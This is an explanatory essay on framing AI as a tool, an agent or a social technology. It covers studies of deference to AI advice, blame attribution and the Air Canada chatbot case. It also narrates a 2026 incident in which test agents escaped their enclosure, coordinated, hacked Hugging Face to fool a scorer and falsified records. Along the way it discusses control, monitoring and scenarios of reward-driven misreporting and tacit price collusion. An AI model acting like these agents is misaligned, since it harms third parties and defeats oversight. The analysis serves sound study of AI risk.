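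Some of those people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. But participants given wrong advice were less accurate than people who had no chatbot, so the advice caused some of the errors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review covering all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments (1,372 participants), adds that consulting the chatbot made people more confident even when its advice was wrong. People deferred to it more if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence or enjoyed thinking less.

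Telling people to be more sceptical may not help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was designed to be right 75 per cent of the time. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, which works out at about 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice. They were therefore only slightly able to tell right advice from wrong. Their final answers were right about 64 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all the advice. More detailed displays of the advice made people agree with the AI more often, but did not make them better at spotting its mistakes.

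A careful reviewer also needs to be willing to say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated that willingness, although the advice was usually wrong. People who were paid for accuracy consulted the AI less and got more answers right.

People catch AI mistakes more reliably on some tasks than on others. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers of default judgments, which courts issue against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. The reviewers considered one legal requirement at a time and caught most of the AI's mistakes. They lost some accuracy by relying on wrong recommendations, but gained more from correct ones.

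How people receive help may explain part of the difference. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that seeing a model's top two answers helped people when the model was right but gave them no significant benefit when it was wrong. It did not find this imbalance when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. An organisation that wants a real check on an AI could therefore ask reviewers to judge a narrow point themselves before showing them the AI's judgement.

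### Risks that a tool's user may not see

An organisation that thinks of AI as a tool may count a person's approval as control, even if the person approves nearly everything. If reviewers work independently and each accepts 80 per cent of wrong advice, two reviewers together let through 64 per cent and three let through 51 per cent. Reviewers who make the same mistakes would let through more. The organisation could test its reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch, but it has little reason to do so if it assumes that approval works.

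The tool framing also suggests that users already know what they want. Suppose someone asks an AI companion for half an hour of conversation each evening, and its developer has trained it on how long people keep talking. After six months the user wants two hours, sees friends less and rates the product more highly than before. The software works, the user agreed to every conversation and nobody misused it. Asking whether users get what they want would not reveal the problem, because the product has changed what they want.

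Another hidden risk comes from training. People often assume that a tool's purpose is whatever its makers say it is, but training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Suppose a company trains a coding agent to fix faults and report when it has finished. The agent can fix 60 per cent of them. The company checks one report in ten, and rewards every claim of success that a check doesn't disprove. If the agent reports honestly, it earns a reward 60 per cent of the time. If it always claims success, it earns one

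0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96,

or 96 per cent of the time, because nine tenths of its false claims escape the check. Training would therefore favour false reports, although nobody asked for them.

A customer who receives one of these reports may mistake it for an ordinary software fault, but correcting that one report would not change the habit.

### What people notice when they see an agent

Someone who sees the coding system as an agent would suspect misalignment and ask what its training rewarded. They would compare its reports when it expects a check with its reports when it doesn't. If it made more false claims when it didn't expect a check, it would have learned about the checks as well as the code, and passing more of the same checks would be poor evidence of honesty. The system could deceive people in this way without being conscious or wanting to mislead anyone.

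The agent framing also draws attention to what happens when several systems respond to one another. For example, two online pharmacies might each use an agent to set the price of a drug every week and instruct it to earn as much as possible. If both charge a high price, each pharmacy earns $10,000 a week. If one undercuts the other, it earns $18,000 that week, but its rival then cuts its price too and each earns $4,000 a week from then on. Over ten weeks, a pharmacy earns $100,000 if both keep their prices high, but only $54,000 if it starts by undercutting. Agents that learn from experience might therefore settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Patients would then pay more, even though an auditor who examined either agent alone would find it doing what its owner had asked.

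Engineers can study these problems without deciding whether AI has a mind. They can use "the agent wants a high price" as shorthand for predicting that it will keep finding ways to get one. The shorthand misleads when people use it to explain who is responsible.

### The people behind the agent

The sentence "The agent lied about the repair" leaves out the company's decision to check only one report in ten, perhaps because checks were expensive. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that humanlike language in policy can draw attention away from the developers and institutions that make such decisions. The philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that AI is a tool built by people with clear interests, and that humanising it helps them avoid responsibility.

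Describing AI models as intelligent agents can also hide the human labour behind them. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, point out that tens of thousands of people rate models' answers so that developers can improve the models. The models also depend on text that many more people wrote. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

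Writers and publishers need each other, but each side wants a larger share of the income. Farrell and colleagues expect AI to sharpen this old conflict, because a few companies own models that can process almost everyone's writing at once. Debating whether the models are intelligent doesn't help decide how much those companies should pay writers.

### AI as a cultural and social technology

Farrell and colleagues, writing in *Science*, think "tool or agent" is the wrong question to start with. They compare large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and democracies, all of which help people use what other people know. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, explains that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as printing did. He describes large language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

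Markets show how this can work without a central intelligence. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most of them know nothing about the mine. The price summarises a lot of information in one number. A government statistic does something similar. In this account, a language model does too when it condenses a huge collection of text. The model also lets people rework that text, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery prose.

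Every such summary leaves something out. Market prices may ignore the damage from carbon emissions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks concentrated on a few key variables and paid little attention to growing instability in the housing market. Language models tend to be less accurate about situations that are rare in their training data. If 70 out of 100 teachers would interpret a poem the same way, a model that always gives the most common interpretation will give theirs to every pupil who asks, and the other 30 teachers' ideas may slowly disappear. Farrell and colleagues think designers could also use models to preserve a variety of ideas, for instance by having models with different perspectives debate one another.

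Their view shows harms that people might miss if they think of AI as a tool. Print and television changed what whole societies believed and wanted, which a hammer does not do. Their view also suggests different remedies. Editors, peer review and libel law limited some of the harm from print, and deposit insurance did the same for banking. People had to create these remedies and keep revising them.

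The weakness of the comparison is that social technologies can act. Companies sign contracts and sue their rivals, and bureaucracies refuse permits and seize property. Farrell and colleagues know that people treat companies and states as agents, but think this is mainly because large systems are hard to think about in any other way. Treating them as agents is also useful. An official can better predict how an oil company will respond to a new tax by treating it as something that pursues profit, without supposing that it has a mind.

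An AI system can do damage without being self-motivated. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the *Science* article, calls it a category error to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making", and Farrell and colleagues compare language models with library catalogues. But unlike a catalogue, a model can delete a company's files if a program carries out its commands. Their description fits the model better than it fits a coding agent built around it.

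Farrell and colleagues could answer that such an agent still gets its knowledge from human writing and its task from a person. That is a good reply to the claim that AI arose independently of people, but it doesn't help the person who has to stop the agent. They also accept that future AI could be more like an intelligent agent, so their view works better as an account of what language models draw on and whom they affect than as a forecast of what developers will build with them.

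### Does wording change who gets the blame?

In 2018, Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 and said that an algorithm had created it. The money went to Obvious, the French art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old who had written code that Obvious apparently reused.

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) modeled an experiment on the sale. Participants read about an artwork that people had made with AI. One version presented the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other as an artist that acted for itself. Participants then said how responsible the AI and various people were for the result, which was either a successful sale or a fine for breaking copyright law.

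The agent version led people to hold the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, and the artist less responsible. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved, the agent version led them to assign a larger share to the technologist and a smaller share to the artist. The agent wording therefore moved responsibility from the person who used the AI to the person who developed its algorithm.

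The published p-value for the AI's share of responsibility is 0.0004, but the test statistic reported with it implies about 0.005, which is still statistically significant. A more serious limitation, which Epstein and colleagues acknowledge, is that the agent version changed both what the AI did and how humanlike it sounded, so readers can't tell which change affected the result.

A later experiment varied the wording less and found a smaller effect. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous advice had put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the program had generated the recommendation, and the company was more prominent. On a scale from 1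 to 100, students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 50 in the first version and 49 in the second.

The researchers did find that students who had used AI very little blamed it more in the agent version, while more experienced students did not. This is weak support for Epstein and colleagues, because the sample was small and the averages barely differed. The researchers also concluded that agent wording reduced the company's responsibility, but the company's average rating was slightly higher in the agent version (72 versus 69). The same article reports that factory workers thought a robot more humanlike after reading that "Paul waits patiently" during their lunch break, but a later study with technology students did not find this effect.

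An AI system's behavior seems to matter more than the words used to describe it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 people read one of three stories in which an AI hacked bank accounts. Participants rated how much the user and the AI had caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | User | AI |
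|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

Participants mainly blamed whoever had chosen the crime, and whether the AI had also chosen the goal made little difference. In another version that included the developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause and blamed the user less, but did not blame the AI any less.

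People can blame an AI without reducing the blame they give its maker, but this depends on how researchers ask. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments in which a humanlike AI received more blame. The company's share fell when participants had to divide blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

### When managers call AI an employee

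Some companies now give AI agents names and job titles. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, and 23 per cent said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The researchers then asked managers to find errors in five documents within 20 minutes. They told managers that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex, but the documents were identical.

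Across the 813 managers in the final analysis, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. It had an effect only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts. In that group, those who thought they were checking ALEX-3's work scored 16 per cent lower on error detection than those checking a tool's, and were 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review. They also assigned themselves 9 points less of the responsibility and the AI 8 points more. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* quotes Wiles's explanation that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but might start to blame the spreadsheet if they called it Steve.

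These results come from a preliminary draft and need replication. If 23 per cent of the final sample belonged to the affected group, each label had only about 60 such managers. The stories also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using it, while those in the ALEX-3 group read that it had worked for them for six months, which might be a reason to check its work less. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary by the consultancy whose researchers worked on the study, reports that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors but omits that the draft found this decline only in the affected group.

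If the effect is real, the person who signs may take less care and still get the blame. Epstein and colleagues mention the "moral crumple zone", where people get angry at whoever is closest to a failure, as when a passenger shouts at a desk clerk about a cancelled flight. A pharmacist who approves hundreds of AI orders a day could be blamed in the same way.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian tribunal has ruled on whether a company can avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the discount, but the airline refused.

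In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

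Calling its chatbot an agent would not have been enough for Air Canada to avoid liability. Employers are usually liable for what their employees do at work, so the airline would normally have been liable for a chatbot that acted on its behalf too. Sookman (2024), a lawyer, sees the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a small extension of earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, because it came from a small-claims case.

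Legislators have since made it harder for companies to blame the machine. A California law passed in 2025 stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, people can claim for injury or damaged property without proving that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

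These rules leave open which company should pay when an agent makes a costly decision. For example, a shop might use one company's agent, which runs on another company's model. The answer could depend on what a court compares the agent with.

| Comparison | Who would pay? | What would be hard for the person harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a website | The shop | Showing that the shop was careless |
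| A product | The maker | Showing that the agent was defective |
| An employee | The shop | Showing that software can commit a legal wrong |
| A separate legal person | The agent | Getting money from software that owns nothing |

Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless. But even if a shop tested its agent thoroughly and supervised it well, the agent might still make an expensive mistake once in 10,000 orders. If the court treated the agent as part of the shop's website, the customer might get nothing, because the shop had taken reasonable care. The shop would have to pay, however careful it had been, if the court treated the agent as an employee and found that the agent had done wrong.

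## How does each framing explain the 2026 break-ins by AI agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data, without being told to. Some people blame OpenAI for handling a powerful tool carelessly, which fits the tool framing. Others blame misaligned agents, which fits the agent framing. Still others blame competition in the industry for rewarding haste. This is a structural risk, the kind that people who see AI as a general purpose technology tend to look for. The incident left detailed records, so it is a good test of these explanations.

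### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work alone and without the internet.

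Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

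The agents had quickly found a shortcut to the flags. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the scorer made no such check. Most of the agents already had a flag that it would have accepted, so the attack could not improve their scores.

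Hugging Face's own investigators had a different view of the motive. They believed the agents were looking for material such as reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues' account of the motive is probably better, because they had about 1,300 records that included the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did. Still, Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the records, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

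### Other cases

Anthropic soon found similar cases. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the company's models had breached three organisations, and *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a fourth case in September. Agents run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (CNA, 2026) names the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

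California sued OpenAI on 16 November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public, and that the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares several definitions of losing control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* also requires that people have no clear way to regain control. OpenAI's agents ignored their limits for weeks, but the company could stop them once it understood what they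 were doing. The July break-in arguably meets the first definition but not the second.

### A company that left its safeguards off

Much of the evidence for a security failure comes from OpenAI itself. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the internal service they were using to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing. The people in charge of the repair did not know that agents had been using it to work together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings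 and failed to act on others.

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had also left off the safeguards it includes for customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but it makes containing the models during the test more important.

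Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI says it discovered the attack through its own security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

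The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. A state suing a company has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, but some security specialists agree with much of it. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security firm Forescout compares the incidents to a firewall that fails because somebody overlooked another connection. He notes that in some of the 2026 cases, a configuration error left a route to the internet open while the models had been told they were in a simulation. A model told this might have treated a real organisation as part of the simulation, so carelessness explains those cases better than misalignment does.

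Carelessness explains the Hugging Face attack less completely. OpenAI had tested the enclosure, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown weaknesses. A company can reasonably expect faulty software to crash or delete the wrong file, but not to spend days looking for a way out. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they don't think 30-year-old security methods will be enough to contain more capable agents.

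### Agents trying to fool a scorer

The best evidence for misalignment, rather than a simple misunderstanding of instructions, is that many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong and carried on. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then continued because it might help with the goal. Wijk and colleagues studied 533 agents that were active on the message board as the attack grew. More than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

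OpenAI thinks training contributed to this behaviour. Complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model, and training then reinforced it. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI had trained some agents to work in teams and believes they carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

The agents also rarely gave up. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Allowing for the number of tasks in each group, the unsolved ones came up

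(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as often as the others. An agent that had learned to report an impossible task and stop would have had little reason to look for help. OpenAI is now training its models to do that.

However, "pursuing a score" doesn't fully describe what the agents were doing. Some volunteered to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help the others. OpenAI found that agents had picked up goals from one another. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

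The break-ins look more like the work of Dafoe's ecology of many interacting systems than of a single superintelligent agent. The agents obstructed one another, as Drexler thought groups of AI systems might, and some ignored requests to pause. They still broke into Hugging Face, so a badly coordinated group can do damage its members could not have done alone.

How worrying this is depends partly on whether the agents would also work against people. They tried to falsify the records of their own work, and at least 7 per cent of the records contained false entries, although all the false entries the investigators noticed were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), a shorter account of the investigation, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents were usually trying to deceive the scorer. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, another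 of the investigators still called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their surroundings. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models had a fixed aim they would pursue anywhere. The drop is only partly reassuring, because an AI company has to train and test its models before it puts them in their final surroundings.

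### An industry in a hurry

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He is accusing one company, whereas if the problem were structural, another company in OpenAI's position would have done much the same thing.

OpenAI's defence comes closer to a structural explanation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company had found. Anthropic and Meta have both reported unauthorised break-ins by their own systems. But the defence illustrates Rohin Shah's worry about the word "structural", because a company can use its industry's failings to excuse its own.

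There is little direct evidence that haste caused the July attack. OpenAI did restart its tests within days of the crash, and staff let a test continue after an alert. People under pressure to finish might make those decisions, but so might people who didn't understand what they were seeing. Competition may explain why companies build agents before anyone can reliably contain them, but it doesn't explain the British case. The AI Security Institute is a government body that sells no models and isn't racing anyone, yet agents went beyond their limits in about 8 per cent of its runs.

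The pauses that followed are mixed evidence on whether competition keeps AI companies from stopping. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It described the cost and delay as significant. So a leading company can stop for a while despite its rivals, at least after a public embarrassment.

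California alleges that an agent in another training run escaped on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. In August, the company had told staff who received its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. It isn't clear whether the September alert was that severe. If California's account is right, an escape so soon after the August pause suggests that the company had resumed some training before it could reliably contain its agents.

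### Can people limit AI's power without perfecting its aims?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people can keep AI safe depends on separating an AI system's capability, meaning what it is able to do, from its power, meaning what it can change in the world. Power also depends on access to computers, money and people. For instance, a model might be capable of attacking a bank but have no network connection. However capable it becomes, somebody still has to give it access or leave a way to get it. People can therefore prevent a disaster by limiting what AI can affect, even if they haven't worked out how to give it the right aims.

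Alignment research aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Control is meant to limit the damage if the system pursues something else, by restricting its access, monitoring it and making sure people can stop it. Kapoor and Narayanan think additional spending would do more good at present on control than on alignment.

The AI Futures Project disputes that control is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is hard to define or to measure on a single scale, so people should focus on power instead. The AI Futures Project replies that size is hard to define too. It isn't obvious whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, people may disagree about which of two clever humans is more intelligent, but Mozart was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew. If AI became that much more capable than people, its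 capability would matter a great deal, however well its owners had restricted it.

The group also expects capability to turn into power. A company could use a superintelligent AI to influence the officials who were slowing the company down. Politicians and armed forces may also give AI access voluntarily. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

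The Hugging Face attack supports part of this objection. Nobody gave the agents access to the internet or to another company's servers. The agents used their capability to get it, so the two steps are less separate than the argument implies when the capability is breaking into computers. Kapoor and Narayanan see this as specific to cyberattacks, which agents can carry out by themselves. They recommend also building defences against other specific dangers, such as biological and military ones, instead of assuming that every rogue agent leads to catastrophe.

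Running many agents at once makes control harder. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in its enclosure. The chance that at least one of them will find a gap is

1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86,

or 86 per cent. On average only two agents would get out, which might do little harm if they were really alone. If they could tell the others, as OpenAI's agents did, hundreds might follow. But the same calculation shows how much good better control can do. If the company made gaps 100 times harder to find, the chance that any agent would get out would fall to about 2 per cent.

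A deeper problem is that control increasingly relies on AI. No human team could read millions of messages in time to stop an attack, so companies use AI models to monitor other models. The investigators also had to use AI assistants, which they found unreliable and too ready to adopt the attackers' point of view. If a monitoring model might side with the agents it watches, its developers need some confidence in its aims. OpenAI's monitoring also depends on agents continuing to write down their plans. Many AI safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would greatly weaken this kind of control. People may be able to control AI without aligning it perfectly, but they probably can't rely on control alone.

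### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan revised some of their views in an essay on the break-ins. Their original essay had traced risks mainly to deployment, and they acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks therefore protects people less than the original essay suggested.

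They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The year before, critics at the AI Futures Project had pointed out that a large social media company released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took Grok down briefly, then restored it, and people kept asking it to check facts.

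Kapoor and Narayanan's remaining concession is that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at cyberattacks. They think this happened because they gave too little weight to how a model can improve quickly at one kind of work while remaining poor at another. An average across the whole economy would have hidden such uneven progress, too.

They maintain that other parts of their view have held up, especially what they call the continuity hypothesis, which says that AI becomes dangerous gradually and that small failures give people time to respond before large ones happen. They point out that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The public also reacted fiercely, even though the damage was fairly small.

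The first half of this is right so far. Hugging Face reported that the agents had opened only five of its customers' datasets, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers. The point about the agents covering their tracks is weaker. They had mostly been trying to fool a scorer, not people, so their failure to hide from people is weak evidence of how well they could have hidden if they had tried. OpenAI also took until 20 July to understand what its agents had been doing since May.

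The hypothesis will soon face a harder test. In a September essay quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, a disaster could follow the warning by little more than a year. Continuity helps only if companies and governments can improve their defences in that time.

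### Which evidence separates the explanations?

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it would have been more surprising under the other. Much of what happened in 2026 would have been about equally surprising under each framing, so it doesn't favor any of them.

| Observation | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's existing type of monitoring would have caught the agents early | Security failure | Better-hidden misalignment could have escaped it |
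| Agents joined in after recognising that the attack was wrong | Misalignment | A gap in the enclosure doesn't explain why they knowingly used it |
| OpenAI resumed testing soon after warnings | Security failure or haste | Both ignorance and pressure could lead to this |
| Several AI companies had break-ins within months | None of them | The companies share security habits, training methods and competitors |
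| Hundreds of agents worked together | None of them | People in each camp can explain it now, but it didn't follow from their explanation beforehand |

There is strong evidence for both a security failure and misalignment, and the two explanations are compatible. Monitoring would probably have stopped the agents, and they probably wouldn't have attacked if they had accepted failure. Haste is more plausible as a reason why OpenAI neglected both problems than as an alternative to these explanations, but this explanation needs better evidence, such as records of what managers told their staff.

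Barrett and colleagues offer a way to combine these explanations, using a method from safety engineering that treats an AI system, the people who run it and their organisation as one control system. An accident can happen if the people lack accurate information, a means of acting on it or enough time, even if the AI works exactly as its developers trained it. In late May, one team at OpenAI had the information, but it didn't reach the people who later decided to restart the tests. If California's account of 20 September is correct, the information then arrived within minutes, but the action came too late.

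After the summer's break-ins, a rogue AI became an easy explanation even for failures that no agent had caused. In November, computer failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, although he was 98 per cent sure that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigators traced them to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

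To learn how much misalignment contributed to the July attack, researchers would have to examine training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants outsiders to investigate, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. OpenAI excluded all of these questions from the investigation in August. In November, it announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would get access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

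## What policies does each framing recommend?

People who see AI as a tool usually want rules for those who make and use it, such as product testing, liability and penalties for criminal use. People who see it as an agent are more likely to want limits on what companies build and how fast, or even a rule that AI must remain a tool. People who see it as a general purpose technology want governments to help the rest of society adapt. In 2026, much of the policy debate was about whether to prioritize improving society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts (resilience) or stopping companies from building or spreading dangerous AI (restriction).

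### Normal for jobs, abnormal for danger

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts about half of the normal technology view. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May 2026, he agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he also asked what would happen if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong, noting that cars changed the world but no car ever turned itself into a fighter jet or a virus.

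Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because it develops abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules against selling products that are too dangerous. They concede that slow diffusion doesn't answer his argument, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise anything. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society does to help the defenders.

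Thompson didn't specify which rules he wanted, so Kapoor and Narayanan gave three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is **precautionary**, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but haven't yet seen.
- It restricts people who are **not directly responsible** for the harm.
- It **bypasses normal government**, for example through an emergency declaration.

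These are matters of degree, and a measure that does more of them needs a better justification. A president who used emergency powers to ban an AI model because criminals might misuse it would be doing all three.

The marks of an extraordinary restriction fit misuse better than they fit misbehaving agents. No outside criminal directed OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face. A rule about how OpenAI tests its agents would restrict the company responsible and respond to harm that had already happened. So whether a restriction on AI companies looks extraordinary depends partly on whether people picture the danger as a bad user or a badly behaved agent.

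Some resilience measures burden honest people in the same way restrictions do. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which burdens suppliers and customers before anyone has used AI to make a virus. They could reasonably reply that the burden on honest customers is very small, but then the size of the burden matters more than whether a policy counts as resilience or restriction.

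### Encryption, uranium and chips

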